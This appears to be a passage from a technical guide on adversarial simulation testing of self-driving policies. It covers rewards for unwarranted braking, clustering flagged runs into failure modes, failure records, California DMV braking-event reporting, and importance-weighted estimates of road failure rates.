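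The hindsight objection applies to both methods. An adversary can earn the full reward with a feint, drifting towards the lane line and straightening up at the last moment, and a search will probably find this quickly. The false lane change that Zhang and colleagues found is a subtle example. The remedy is again to calculate b_req from forecasts made when the policy began to respond. Suppose 5% of cars that drift like this cross the line, and avoiding them takes braking of 5 m/s². To cover 99% of the possible continuations, the policy must brake at 5 m/s², so a response of 7 m/s² earns the adversary a reward of 2 instead of 7. The forecasts must not come from the policy's own prediction model, which could repeat a mistake like the one that produced the 12 m/s² demand.

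Swerves need a separate score. When gentle braking would have been enough, a tester can count all the sideways movement that the adversary provoked, with extra weight for any that enters the next lane. For stops, the score can be the time spent stationary while the conditions of a planning invariant hold. If these were added to the braking score, the largest of the three would dominate the total, so it is simpler to run a separate search for each.

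The score could also include the extra braking that the overreaction forces on the car behind. For the third car, starting 20 m back with a driver who reacts in 1 s, this is 3.0 m/s². This gap has to stay fixed, because a search that controlled it would raise the score by moving the third car closer. At 10 m, the same braking by the policy scores 7.1 m/s².

Before relying on such a reward, a tester can try it on policies whose faults are known. Kim and colleagues checked their oracles this way, by creating 500 scenarios with deliberate errors such as disabled traffic-light detection, and the oracles caught 496. For overreaction, the tester could make a policy brake at 7 m/s² whenever a car merges between 14 and 16 m ahead, a fault the search should find. The search should find almost nothing in a second policy that never brakes harder than b_req, and any high score there would point to a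 mistake in the paired run or the measurement of the braking. To check b_req itself, the tester can run the search on a third policy, a competent driver model built without reference to b_req. If the search keeps finding large overreactions in that model, b_req is probably too low.

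## Sorting flagged runs into failure modes

A search that rewards unwarranted braking may return several hundred flagged runs, many of them showing the same fault at slightly different gaps and speeds. Engineers need a much shorter list of failure modes, each covering runs with the same trigger, response and probable cause. A tester produces this list by repeating each run, removing whatever isn't needed to provoke the response, describing the run in a few numbers, grouping similar runs and inspecting a representative run from each group.

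### Reproducing the run

The same encounter can end differently when a tester runs it again. Some policies are partly random, and simulators add variation through rounding errors, the order in which parallel programs finish, and delays in processing images. *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions* (Valle, Ali and Arrieta, 2026) cites a study of driving simulators in which up to 74% of the tests in some configurations gave inconsistent results.

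The tester first repeats the run with identical settings and the adversary's recorded motion. If the result changes, the simulator or the policy contains randomness that the settings don't control. The tester then changes the random seed, the number that fixes the sequence of random choices, and shifts the adversary's start about a tenth of a second earlier and later.

A handful of repeats is too few to detect intermittent failures reliably. If a policy brakes violently in 20% of repeats, the chance of seeing no violent braking is about 11% with ten repeats and about 0.1% with 30. Valle and colleagues use 30 by default. Even 30 repeats give only an approximate failure rate. If 24 of them fail, the 95% confidence interval is about 61% to 92%.

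A car that brakes violently in one mild cut-in out of five is dangerous, so a low rate is no reason to discard a run. A response caused by a simulator defect is a better candidate for removal. *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) runs each failing test in three simulators and counts the failure as valid only if it occurs in all three. This rule could also reject a real fault, for instance if only one simulator models how long brakes take to build up force. It seems safer to give runs that this rule rejects a lower priority than to delete them.

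### Reducing the encounter

A generated scene may contain a dozen road users, most of which have nothing to do with the policy's response. *A Systematic Mapping Study on the Debugging of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2026) uses the term "scenario simplification" for removing irrelevant road users and stretches of time.

Delta debugging automates this. The algorithm removes a large part of the test, often half, and runs what is left. If the failure persists, the algorithm keeps the smaller test. If not, it restores the part and tries removing smaller pieces. It stops when the test is 1-minimal, meaning removing any single remaining element would make the failure disappear. A smaller failing test may still exist, because the algorithm doesn't try every combination.

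Suppose the invented cut-in came from a scene with six more cars. If the policy still brakes at 7 m/s² without them, the tester can leave them out. The tester should check the third car, 20 m behind, separately. If removing it stops the braking, the policy was reacting to that car, as in some of the Zoox crashes. Otherwise, the third car was not the trigger, and the tester needs it only to measure the consequences of the braking.

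The tester next makes the manoeuvre milder. Raising the adversary's speed from 22 to 24 m/s lowers the required deceleration from 0.3 to 0.03 m/s². If the policy still brakes at 7 m/s², the trigger does not require a closing speed of 3 m/s, and the response is even less justified. The tester can also widen the gap in the same way.

Because outcomes are random, one run cannot show whether a reduced test still fails. Valle and colleagues run each candidate 30 times. They use Fisher's exact test to compare how often the original and reduced versions fail, and the Mann–Whitney U test to compare the characteristics of the failures. They treat a p-value above 0.05 in the Mann–Whitney test as a sign that the failure is the same. This criterion is lenient, because a test on a small sample can easily miss a real difference.

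Running 30 simulations per candidate is slow, so a faster version runs each candidate once and accepts it provisionally if the failure resembles the original. It does the full 30 runs only when the failure seems to have disappeared. Reduced tests often reproduced the failure more reliably than the originals, apparently because the removed parts had been adding randomness. The experiments used a lift-dispatching system and a small wheeled robot, so the result is encouraging for driving tests but not conclusive.

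Reduction can also replace one fault with another. In reactive traffic, removing a slow lorry may let the car behind it speed up and provoke a different hard stop. *Bug2Scenario* (2026) faces the same problem when creating variants of a known failure that should keep its cause. It sorts unsuccessful variants into those that the simulator can't run properly, those that produce no failure and those that produce a different one. A reduced run should count as the same overreaction only if the policy still responds abruptly to the same road user in a situation that doesn't require it.

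### Describing a run in six features

After reduction, a run usually has only one other road user, so a short list of features can describe it. Onset is the moment the abrupt response begins.

| Feature | How to measure it | Invented cut-in | Scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relative position | Gap to the adversary at onset, negative if it is behind | 15 m | 10 m |
| Relative speed | Closing speed at onset | 3 m/s | 5 m/s |
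| Manoeuvre type | Label for what the adversary did | Cut-in | – |
| Peak braking | Strongest deceleration in the event | 7 m/s² | 5 m/s² |
| Lateral displacement | Largest departure from the path planned before the adversary moved | 0 m | 1 m |
| Excess | Peak braking minus required deceleration at onset | 6.7 m/s² | 5 m/s² |

The scale for each measurement is the difference that the tester considers large. Without scaling, a 10 m difference in the gap would outweigh a 1 m difference in lateral displacement, even though the 1 m difference may determine whether the car enters the next lane. Comparing encounters with a vehicle alongside also requires that vehicle's lateral position.

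In the following invented runs, nobody swerves, so lateral displacement is zero throughout.

| Run | Adversary's manoeuvre | Gap at onset | Closing speed | Peak braking | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Cut-in | 15 m | 3 m/s | 7 m/s² | 6.7 m/s² |
| B | Cut-in | 18 m | 2 m/s | 6 m/s² | 5.9 m/s² |
| C | Cut-in | 0.75 m | 3 m/s | 7 m/s² | 1.0 m/s² |
| D | Stays in the next lane | 12 m | 3 m/s | 7 m/s² | 7.0 m/s² |

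Run A is the familiar cut-in. Run C starts with the same cut-in, but the policy does nothing for 4.75 s and then has to brake hard to avoid contact. The two runs have the same adversary and the same peak braking, but the policy overreacts in A and reacts too late in C. Sorting by peak braking alone would group A, C and D together and leave out B, the run most like A.

### Grouping runs by distance

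To group the runs, a tester needs a distance that can handle both numbers and labels. A simple one, adapted from Gower's distance in statistics, is the average difference across the six features:

d(x, y) = (1/6) · Σ min(1, |x_i − y_i| / s_i)

where s_i is the scale of feature i. The manoeuvre type contributes 0 if the labels match and 1 if they don't. The cap of 1 prevents any single feature from dominating.

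Runs A and B differ by 0.3 in gap, 0.2 in closing speed, 0.2 in peak braking and 0.16 in excess, which gives a distance of 0.14. The distance is 0.23 from A to D and 0.33 from A to C.

Agglomerative clustering then builds the groups from the bottom up:

1. Put every run in a group of its own.
2. Find the two groups with the smallest average distance between their members.
3. Merge them if that distance is below a chosen cutoff, and return to step 2.
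4. Stop when no pair of groups is close enough.

With a cutoff of 0.25, A and B merge, while C and D stay separate. The average distance from D to the merged group is 0.30, so a cutoff of 0.32 would add D as well. Because the data don't determine the right cutoff, a tester has to choose one by sorting a sample of runs by hand and seeing which value best reproduces that sorting.

The natural representative of each group is the run with the smallest average distance to the other members. An engineer should watch both this run and the member furthest from it, because if the group mixes two faults, the two runs will often show different ones.

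### Published groupings of driving failures

Rempe and colleagues search for collisions using a learned traffic model. They describe each crash by the adversary's direction and heading relative to the test vehicle at impact, then group the crashes with k-means, which places a chosen number of centres, assigns each crash to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average of its crashes, and repeats the last two steps. They used ten centres and named the resulting groups by looking at examples.

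"Head On" was the most common crash type. The groups became more informative when Rempe and colleagues tried many parameter settings for their rule-based planner, because most of the head-on crashes and crashes from behind occurred at every setting. Tuning would not have prevented them because the planner could not change lanes, so the developers needed to add that ability.

This description works for crashes but not for overreactions, because a run without contact has no moment of impact and the features don't include what the test vehicle did. If runs A and C had both ended in contact with the car ahead, they would have been put in the same group.

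In *Dynasto*, Humeniuk, Hamdaqa and colleagues (2026) describe a failure by its sequence of events instead. They tested two trained motorway policies against an adversary that had to keep a safe distance. They first removed near-duplicate failures by comparing the vehicles' relative positions and speeds over the last eight steps before each collision. This comparison was too sensitive for the next stage, because two cut-ins with slightly different sideways offsets could look like different failures.

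For that stage, rules turn each time step of a run into a code, such as 6 for a cut-in by the adversary, 7 for braking in the same lane, 999 for a collision and 0 for no event. The distance between two runs' code sequences is the Levenshtein distance, the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one into the other. Links connect each run to its most similar runs and are stronger for smaller distances. The Leiden algorithm then searches for groups with many strong links inside and few to the outside. This sorted about 200 failures per policy into about 12 groups.

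The distance can treat a change in when the adversary cuts in as larger than the removal of the cut-in. In Humeniuk and colleagues' example sequence, 0, 0, 0, 6, 0, 0, 7, 7, 999, the distance is 2 if the adversary cuts in one step earlier, but only 1 if it never cuts in, because a single substitution removes the 6. Dropping the zeros and merging repeated codes before the comparison would fix this, since an earlier cut-in would then make no difference.

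A tester looking for overreactions would also have to add codes. The list covers lane changes by the test vehicle and braking by the adversary but not braking by the test vehicle, so the 7 m/s² stop would not appear in the sequence.

Humeniuk and colleagues used about 100 human-labeled scenarios, sorted into seven groups, to choose the method's settings, so agreement with those labels is not an independent test of the method. When they watched videos from representative groups, they described about five patterns, including failing to brake for a slowing car and changing lanes too close to the adversary. Some of the method's 12 groups may therefore be variants of the same fault.

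### Labels from language models

*Unsupervised Discovery of Failure Taxonomies from Deployment Logs* (Gupta, Ciftci and Bansal, 2025) replaces hand-made features with written explanations. A model that can interpret images explains the probable cause of each failure. A language model then sorts the explanations into categories several times, using differently worded instructions, and merges the results into one list. Finally, it assigns each failure to the categories that fit.

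The main check against human labels used robots doing kitchen tasks. Experts had already defined eight types of failure, and the merged list covered all eight. The assignment of individual failures scored 85.5% on F1, a measure that combines missed cases and false ones. However, the explanations matched the experts' in only 76% of simulated videos and 57% of real ones. A model can evidently produce a sensible list of categories while misexplaining many individual cases. Language models also scored the explanations and the categories, so those results are less independent than they look.

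For driving, Gupta and colleagues used 1,500 dashcam videos of crashes and near misses by human drivers. The categories, such as rear-end collisions and unsafe cut-ins, resembled an established US government list of crash types, but they had no expert labels to check the categories against. They warn that the explanations can be plausible but wrong, and that there is no single correct set of categories.

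Video is a poor source for runs such as A and C, where the important quantities are how hard the car braked and how hard it needed to brake, because the simulator has already recorded both. A more cautious way to use a language model is to group the runs by their measured features, have the model propose a name and description for each group, and ask an engineer to check these against the group's representative run.

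### A wrong forecast or a bad plan

Runs grouped by what happened can still have different causes. For example, in a policy that forecasts other vehicles' paths before planning its own, an abrupt response can start in either the forecasting or the planning stage.

In *Challenger*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) altered the path of one vehicle in recorded nuScenes traffic, rendered the result as realistic video, and gave it to four end-to-end policies. On average, UniAD's planned path hit something in 3.95% of the adversarial samples, compared with 0.29% of the originals. The team then reviewed some of UniAD's and SparseDrive's failures by hand and found two common kinds.

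In misforecasting, the policy bases its plan on a wrong prediction of the other vehicle's path. In one scene, a car on the right was about to overtake, but UniAD predicted that the car would turn right, so UniAD did not yield. Xu and colleagues suspect that cars in the right-hand lane usually turned right in the training data. In misplanning, the forecast is reasonably accurate but the plan is still unsafe. For example, SparseDrive planned a left turn even though it predicted that a car would overtake on the left.

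Xu and colleagues don't report how common each kind was, and all their examples are collisions. Their evaluation was also open-loop, a limitation they acknowledge in the version published in 2026. The distinction applies equally well to overreaction. In the experiment by Zhang and colleagues, a neighbouring car's slight drift led a planner to command 12 m/s² of braking because the forecast was wrong and the plan followed from it.

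A tester can tell whether the plan or the forecast caused a braking event by calculating how much braking the policy's forecast would have required. In run A, if the policy predicted that the adversary would hold 22 m/s, the forecast required 0.3 m/s² and the plan was at fault. If it predicted an emergency stop at 8 m/s², the forecast required 6.9 m/s², so the plan was reasonable and the forecast was at fault. A forecast that assigns probabilities to several possible paths is harder to judge. A policy that gives a lane change a 5% chance isn't wrong just because the adversary stayed in its lane, and only many similar runs can show whether 5% was too high.

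The displayed forecast may also have little influence on the plan, since a network can produce both from the same internal data. To check this, the tester can replace the forecast with the adversary's true path, if the software allows it, and repeat the run. If the hard braking disappears, the forecast caused it. If nothing changes, either something else caused the braking or the planner ignores the forecast.

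Checking whether other policies fail in the same scene can also help identify a failure's cause. Xu and colleagues selected scenes in which one of the four policies failed and ran the other three on them. Depending on the pair, the second policy failed in 45% to 85% of the scenes. The policies may share weaknesses because their training data was similar, or the scenes may have been hard. A failure that only one policy shows is more likely to come from that policy's design or training.

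### When the policy exposes no forecast

Some end-to-end policies output only a path or a steering and braking command, but the tester can still find out what triggers the response by changing one thing at a time. If the policy brakes when the adversary drifts towards the lane line, but not when the drift is removed, the drift is the trigger. The policy may have wrongly forecast a lane change, or it may have learned to brake whenever a neighbour drifts, without predicting anything.

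The timing of the braking sometimes narrows down the failure mode. In run A, the policy keeps braking at 7 m/s² for about a second after the speeds match. Even if the adversary had made an emergency stop during that second, the policy would have needed to brake at no more than 5.4 m/s², provided it responded immediately. No prediction that the adversary will brake in its lane explains the harder braking, so either the policy plans badly or its estimate of the adversary's distance or speed is wrong. Supplying exact positions would distinguish these two causes, but this test can't be run on a policy that accepts only images.

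Researchers can also train a small network to predict the adversary's path from the policy's internal values. Accurate predictions would show that those values contain the information, but not that the policy uses it. If the evidence doesn't identify a cause, the record should list the trigger and mark the cause as unknown, because engineers who rely on a guess may repair the wrong component.

### Splitting one fault and merging two

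Sorting crashes by direction of impact can split one fault across several groups. The planner tested by Rempe and colleagues could not change lanes, which caused both head-on crashes and crashes from behind. A developer who treated each group as a separate problem would have underestimated the fault and might have tried to fix it several times. Splitting a fault also distorts comparisons between search methods, because a method that finds many variants of one fault appears to have found many faults.

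Merging is usually worse. If a group contains both A and C, an engineer may look at A, make the policy brake less for cut-ins, and close the case. The late braking in C remains, and the change may have made it more dangerous.

It therefore makes sense to start with a strict cutoff that produces too many groups, and to merge groups only when there is evidence that they share a cause. The best evidence comes from repairing the policy. If one change removes the response in two groups, they were probably one mode. If some runs in a group still fail after the repair, the group contained more than one mode. Retraining a network gives weaker evidence than changing a line of code, because retraining alters many responses at once and may remove two unrelated faults together.

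### Checking whether a mode is new

A mode is new to the developer if it doesn't match anything in the existing catalogue. The tester can calculate its distance to the stored runs, but comparing only representatives is risky. If the catalogue held only run A from its mode, run D would be 0.23 away, inside the cutoff of 0.25, and the tester would class it as known. If the catalogue held both A and B, D's average distance to them would be 0.30, and the tester would class it as new. The tester should also require a matching trigger and probable cause before treating two modes as the same.

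The tester also runs the reduced encounter on the previous version of the policy to find out where the failure mode came from, and runs the existing test scenarios on the current version, with the current braking and steering measures, to find out why nobody had noticed it.

| Preceding version responds abruptly | Existing scenarios provoke the response | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | An old fault that the tests provoked but did not report |
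| Yes | No | An old fault that the tests never reached |
| No | Yes | A fault introduced by the update, which the existing tests can catch |
| No | No | A fault introduced by the update, which the existing tests would miss |

The first row quite likely applies to overreactions, because cut-in tests that counted only collisions could have provoked hard braking in every version without anyone noticing. Fixing that requires a better oracle, while the problems in the second and fourth rows require new scenarios.

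The preceding version of the policy may handle the encounter normally even if it has the same fault, because the search tuned the encounter to the current version. The older version may approach at a different speed, so that the adversary merges 20 m ahead instead of 15 m, or it may show the fault at slightly different gaps. Before concluding that the update introduced the fault, the tester should confirm that the intended cut-in took place and repeat it across a range of gaps and speeds, with several seeds for each.

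## Recording failures and reading their rates

A developer can recognise an old failure mode only if the catalogue describes it well enough for another engineer to reproduce it. People will also count the catalogue's entries and compare the counts between versions or companies. Those counts are easy to misread because an adversarial search produces failures far more often than ordinary traffic does.

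### What a failure record contains

Replaying a failure requires a record of everything that influenced the original run. A version name such as "4.2" may refer to several networks, so the record should also include a hash, a short code calculated from the network's files that changes whenever they do. The record should list the adversary's position, heading and speed at every time step, because repeating the search with the same settings may produce a different adversary.

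Many policies take the last second or two of motion as input. If a replay starts when the adversary enters the lane, such a policy lacks that history and may respond differently, so the recording should begin a few seconds earlier.

Here is a record for the invented cut-in. The version numbers, seeds, threshold and labels are invented too.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Policy under test | Version 4.2, with a hash of its network and settings |
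| Simulator | Version 2.8, time step 0.05 s, brakes modelled without delay |
| Random seeds | 17 for the policy, 5 for the traffic |
| Map and starting state | Straight motorway, map version 31; all three vehicles from 3 s before the cut-in |
| Adversary's trajectory | Stored file; enters the lane 15 m ahead and holds 22 m/s |
| Third car | 20 m behind at 25 m/s; driver reacts after 1 s |
| Response | Peak braking 7 m/s² for 1.5 s; 10.5 m/s lost; no sideways movement |
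| Baseline without the cut-in | No braking |
| Required deceleration at onset | 0.3 m/s² |
| Rerun with braking capped at 1 m/s² | No contact; smallest gap 10.5 m |
| Threshold | Excess braking above 3 m/s² |
| Oracle verdict | Unwarranted (oracle version 3) |
| Repeats | Same response in 30 of 30 |
| Failure mode | Overreaction to a mild cut-in; cause unknown |
| Severity | Moderate; the third car must brake at 3.2 m/s² |
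| Status | Open |

The measurements and the verdict need separate fields because the verdict may change. If the team later lowers the threshold to 2 m/s², it can apply the new limit to the stored motion without rerunning the simulation. It should keep the old verdict next to the new one. Otherwise, when the number of failures changes, nobody will know whether the policy or the rule changed.

Severity depends on the assumed following vehicle, so grades are comparable across records only if every record uses the same gap and reaction time. The status field should at least distinguish failures that are open, repaired, impossible to reproduce, and accepted. An accepted failure also needs the name of the person who accepted it and the reason.

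### Regression tests and a new search

A regression test is a stored test that developers rerun after each change to check that an old fault has not returned. The test for the cut-in needs both a peak braking limit of 3 m/s² and a minimum gap. With the braking limit alone, a policy that ignored the adversary and hit it after 5 s would pass. A minimum gap of 6 m would require the policy to brake at 0.5 m/s² or more.

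Retraining may have taught the network to handle only this one encounter, so the test should include similar ones, such as those with gaps from 13 to 17 m and adversary speeds from 21 to 24 m/s. It should also include an encounter that requires firm braking, to check whether retraining merely weakened the policy's braking. For example, if the adversary brakes at 4 m/s² as it enters the lane, a policy that responds after half a second must brake at 5 m/s² to avoid contact.

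A policy that passes every test has been checked only on the encounters in the catalogue. In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) measured how much such testing can miss. They tested a simulated car that fails by hitting a wall on randomly shaped tracks, and a simulated humanoid that fails by falling over. They compared random starting conditions, conditions that had caused failures during training, and conditions chosen using a network that predicts failure. They trained this network on the failures of earlier, weaker versions of the same agent. The search draws a batch of random conditions and runs the one with the highest predicted chance of failure.

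| Search method | Episodes to find a failure, driving | Episodes to find a failure, humanoid |
|---|---|---|
| Random conditions | 1,000 | 110,000 |
| Replay of earlier failures | None found | 10,000 |
| Learned failure predictor | 5 | 33 |

The figures are medians over five trained agents. In the driving test, fewer than 20 of the stored conditions were possible under the test's own rules, and none of them caused a crash, although the agents still crashed about once in every 1,000 random episodes. Replay also found no failures for one of the five humanoid agents. Uesato and colleagues explain that an agent can learn to handle the particular cases it trained on while still failing in others. The same could happen to a driving policy retrained on its own catalogue of failures.

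The developer therefore has to run the search again on the new policy. The old adversary learned to exploit the old policy's behavior, and the repaired policy may overreact at 20 m instead of 15 m, or brake too late. Failures of earlier versions can guide the new search, as in the humanoid experiment, but only if the new version fails in similar ways. Part of the budget should therefore go to a search that doesn't use earlier failures.

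### California's braking-event report

Regulators receive a much shorter record. On 28 April 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) announced new rules for automated vehicles, and *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) lists hard braking among the new safety metrics. The rule itself is in California DMV's *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*. Companies must report a braking event if the vehicle, driving itself on a public road with a posted limit of at least 35 mph (15.6 m/s), meets both of these conditions:

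- It brakes at more than 5 m/s² for at least 0.5 s.
- The braking reduces its speed by at least 3 m/s.

Companies must report monthly, by the thirtieth of the following month, even if they had no events to report. This duty begins 120 days after the regulations take effect. The braking rule gives no calendar date, but if the regulations took effect on the day of the announcement, the duty began on 26 August 2026.

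California DMV's *Braking Event Reporting Template* (2025) has fields for the permit type, date, time, vehicle and location, plus the five below. The second column of values is for a real emergency, in which the adversary cuts in at the same place and then brakes to a stop at 8 m/s².

| Field | Invented cut-in | Cut-in followed by an emergency stop |
|---|---|---|
| Object that the system perceived as the trigger | Another vehicle | Another vehicle |
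| Range | 15 m | 15 m |
| Closing rate | 3 m/s | 3 m/s |
| Speed reduction | 10.5 m/s | 25 m/s |
| Highest braking rate, averaged over 0.5 s | 7 m/s² | 8 m/s² |

A reader can estimate the required deceleration from the range and closing rate. The estimate is 0.3 m/s² for both events. This is right for the first event but far too low for the second, because the other vehicle was braking and the form has no field for that. A reader can use the estimate to choose which events to examine, but not to determine whether the braking was necessary.

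The object field can also contain a road user such as a pedestrian, an object on or beside the road, or "no recognized object". Events with no recognized object deserve attention first, because nothing the system identified explains the braking. Some may still be correct responses to something real that the system could not classify.

The form has no field for a following vehicle, so a stop on an empty road looks the same as one that forced a motorcyclist to brake. It also doesn't record steering, the cause, the software version or whether the stop was needed. The missing version is surprising because California DMV's *Initial Statement of Reasons* explains that permit applications include it so that the department can track risks by version. A reader of the braking reports cannot do that without knowing which version each vehicle was running that day.

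An earlier draft would have made companies describe the factors behind each event and any remedy. According to California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons*, the department dropped this requirement because it would take a lot of manual work. The department can still request such details, including the software version and the other road users involved, when it investigates an incident.

The department also changed the threshold to avoid collecting "benign safety maneuvers" that might mislead the public, and limited reporting to faster roads, where unexpected braking is more likely to cause a collision. Both choices keep the number of reports manageable but miss some events. A vehicle that brakes at 4.9 m/s² for 4 s loses almost 20 m/s without triggering a report, and many city streets are excluded because their speed limits are below 35 mph.

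Companies separately report their monthly test mileage, but that mileage covers all public roads, so a fleet's events per mile depends partly on where it drives. Suppose two fleets each have one reportable event for every 10,000 miles on roads posted at 35 mph or higher. If such roads make up 90% of one fleet's mileage and 30% of the other's, the first fleet will appear to brake hard three times as often.

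The same rules abolished reports of disengagements, which occur when a test vehicle leaves autonomous mode. The department accepted the industry's argument that many disengagements were routine and had little to do with safety. A similar objection could apply to braking counts, since many hard stops are correct.

### Unknown scenarios in the safety case

California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* also requires companies to report braking events when they apply to deploy vehicles outside a testing programme. The application must include events from the previous 12 months and describe the safety case, the structured argument that the vehicle poses no unreasonable risk.

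California DMV states that the safety case's description of testing "may include" how the testing approach covers "known unsafe and unknown unsafe scenarios", which match the two hazardous areas in ISO 21448. The DMV offers this as an example of suitable content and sets no minimum amount of searching or limit on the remaining risk. It wants an account of how the evidence supports the argument, not all the evidence, though it may ask outside experts to review the case.

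A catalogue of failures can be used to estimate the chance that the next failure belongs to an unseen mode. By the Good–Turing estimate, this chance is roughly the number of modes seen exactly once divided by the total number of failures. If 200 flagged runs fall into 12 modes, and three of those modes contain only one run each, the estimate is 3 / 200, or 1.5%.

This estimate assumes that the runs are independent draws from one fixed test. A search that keeps returning to its best results violates that assumption and will make the catalogue look more complete than it is. The estimate also doesn't cover encounters that the test cannot generate. If no run contains a motorcyclist approaching from behind, the 1.5% excludes every failure involving one.

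### From a test rate to a road rate

Suppose a test has 200 runs, half of them cut-ins, and the policy brakes without need in 30 runs, all of them cut-ins. The failure rate in the test is 15%. The rate on the road will be far lower if cut-ins like these are rare in ordinary traffic, because the tester chose to make half of the runs cut-ins. *TeraSim* (2025) makes the same objection to crash rates from predefined scenarios, whose frequency in a test does not match their frequency on the road.

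The correction uses two probabilities for each encounter x: its natural probability P(x) and its probability in the test, Q(x). Let c(x) be 1 if the policy fails and 0 if it doesn't. The failure rate on the road is then

p = Σ P(x) · c(x)

Multiplying and dividing each term by Q(x) changes nothing, but gives

p = Σ Q(x) · [P(x) / Q(x)] · c(x)

This is an average over encounters that occur as often as they do in the test. The tester can therefore estimate it from n test runs:

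p ≈ (1/n) · Σ W_i · c_i, where W_i = P(x_i) / Q(x_i)

W is the importance weight. It is small for encounters that the test makes more common than they are on the road. If one natural encounter in 1,000 is a cut-in of the tested kind, the calculation is as follows:

1. Each cut-in has a weight of 0.001 / 0.5 = 0.002.
2. The 30 failures add up to 30 × 0.002 = 0.06.
3. Dividing by all 200 runs gives 0.0003 failures per encounter, or about one in 3,300.

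The tester converts the failure rate per encounter into a rate per mile by multiplying it by the number of encounters per mile, using the same definition of an encounter in both rates.

The weights must also account for the kinds of cut-in that are overrepresented in the test. Suppose all 30 failures occurred at gaps between 14 and 16 m, a range that contains half of the test's cut-ins but only 5% of natural ones. The probability of such an encounter is then 0.00005 in natural driving and 0.25 in the test, so each failure has a weight of 0.0002. The estimate drops to 0.00003, a tenth of the earlier figure.

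A tester can calculate Q only for a test that draws encounters at random with known probabilities. An optimising search has no such probabilities, because each proposal depends on the last. The tester can still use the search's failures to decide where to sample more heavily, then draw a fresh set of runs and apply the weights to those.

### Origins and later versions

Uesato and colleagues applied importance weighting to trained agents in 2018, using their failure predictor to choose the test probabilities. Their method draws a starting condition from the natural distribution and keeps it with a probability equal to the square root of its predicted chance of failure. A condition with a 64% predicted chance of failure is therefore eight times as likely to be kept as one with a 1% chance. If the predictions are correct, this choice gives the least variable estimate when the outcome of each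 run also depends on chance.

To estimate the failure rate within a factor of three in 95% of attempts, the driving tests needed 750 episodes with the predictor and 11,000 with random testing. The humanoid tests needed 15,000 with the predictor and about 510,000 with random testing. These gains are much smaller than those for finding a single failure, because estimating a rate requires sampling all the ways the agent can fail.

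Shuo Feng and colleagues applied the approach to interactive traffic in 2021 with an environment that mixes natural and adversarial driving. In 2023, they used reinforcement learning to train the vehicles that create the danger. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) describes a later version in which most surrounding vehicles drive as they would in ordinary traffic, while one is more likely than usual to make a dangerous manoeuvre.

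In this kind of test, the weight of a run is the product of the weights of its steps. Suppose a natural driver would cut in at a given moment with probability 0.0001 and then brake with probability 0.01. If the test raises these probabilities to 0.1 and 0.5, the weights are 0.001 and 0.02, and their product is 0.00002.

The dangerous vehicle's behaviour is a mixture of natural driving and manoeuvres that a simplified model predicts to be risky. The natural driving protects against errors in that model. If natural driving makes up 10% of the mixture, every manoeuvre is at least a tenth as likely in the test as on the road, so the weight of a single step is at most 10.

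### How the estimate goes wrong

An error in the natural probability changes the estimate by the same factor. If three in 1,000 natural encounters are cut-ins of the tested kind, instead of one, the estimate should have been 0.0009 rather than 0.0003. Only more data about real traffic can reveal this error, however many simulations are run. At a rate of one in 1,000, a recording of 10,000 encounters would contain about ten such cut-ins, and observing ten would give a 95% confidence interval for the natural probability of about 0.0005 to 0.0018.

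*Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (2026) acknowledges that dangerous events may occur at the wrong rate even in otherwise realistic simulated traffic, because recordings contain so few of them. Its remedy is to adjust how often simulated drivers make particular errors until the mix of crashes resembles real crash statistics. This assumes that doubling the probability of an error doubles the number of crashes it causes.

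That calibration helps little with overreactions. A mild cut-in rarely leads to a crash between human drivers, so crash statistics hardly constrain estimates of how often such cut-ins happen. Recorded traffic is a better source for those estimates.

The other danger is that the test rarely or never produces some kind of failure. If Q is zero for an encounter that occurs naturally and makes the policy fail, the estimate omits that failure. A very small Q is almost as bad. Suppose the policy also brakes needlessly whenever a motorcyclist approaches quickly from behind, which happens in one natural encounter in 1,000 but only one test run in 10,000. The true rate is then 0.0013.

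A test of 200 runs has a 98% chance of including no such motorcyclist, in which case the estimate stays near 0.0003. In the remaining 2% of tests, a single run with a weight of 10 adds 0.05 to the estimate. The estimate is unbiased, meaning that its average over many repeated tests is correct. But any one test will almost certainly give a figure that is much too low, and the error will not show in the spread among its 200 runs.

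Ordinary encounters matter for the same reason. In the original example, the 100 runs that were not cut-ins produced no failures, but each had a weight of about 2, so a single failure would have added 0.01, over 30 times the whole estimate. With no failures in 100 runs, the tester can say with 95% confidence only that the policy fails in fewer than about 3% of ordinary encounters. Lowering that limit to 0.0003 would take roughly 10,000 ordinary runs without a failure. Until then, 0.0003 covers only the contribution of cut-ins to the policy's overall failure rate.

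Uesato and colleagues suggest running random testing alongside the weighted test. The tester uses the estimate from random testing if it finds at least several failures, and the weighted estimate otherwise. Running both at most doubles the amount of testing, but it doesn't help with failures too rare for either test to find.

### Comparing versions of a policy

Errors in the natural probabilities partly cancel when a developer only wants to know whether a new version is better than the old one, because they affect both versions. The comparison can still be wrong if the versions face different tests.

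Running both versions through the same fixed encounters gives the most precise comparison. Suppose the old version brakes needlessly in 30 of 100 cut-ins and the new one in 20. If each version faced its own random set, the 95% confidence interval for the improvement would run from −2 to 22 percentage points, so the new version might be no better. If both faced the same 100 cut-ins, the tester can focus on those where their results differed. Perhaps only the old version failed in 12 cut-ins and only the new one in two. If the versions were equally good, a split at least that uneven would occur only about 1.3% of the time.

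If the fixed set consists of failures found by searching against the old version, the old version will fail in nearly all of them, and almost any change to the policy will look like an improvement. Drawing encounters from traffic avoids this problem, as does pooling failures from equal searches against both versions.

When a team compares two versions of a policy by searching for failures, it has to use the same search method and number of simulations for both. A team that runs 1,000 simulations on the old version and 10,000 on the new one may find more failures in the new version even if it is the better policy. Repeating the search on each version with different seeds shows how much the result depends on chance. The team should then compare how many failure modes it found in each version, rather than how many runs were flagged.

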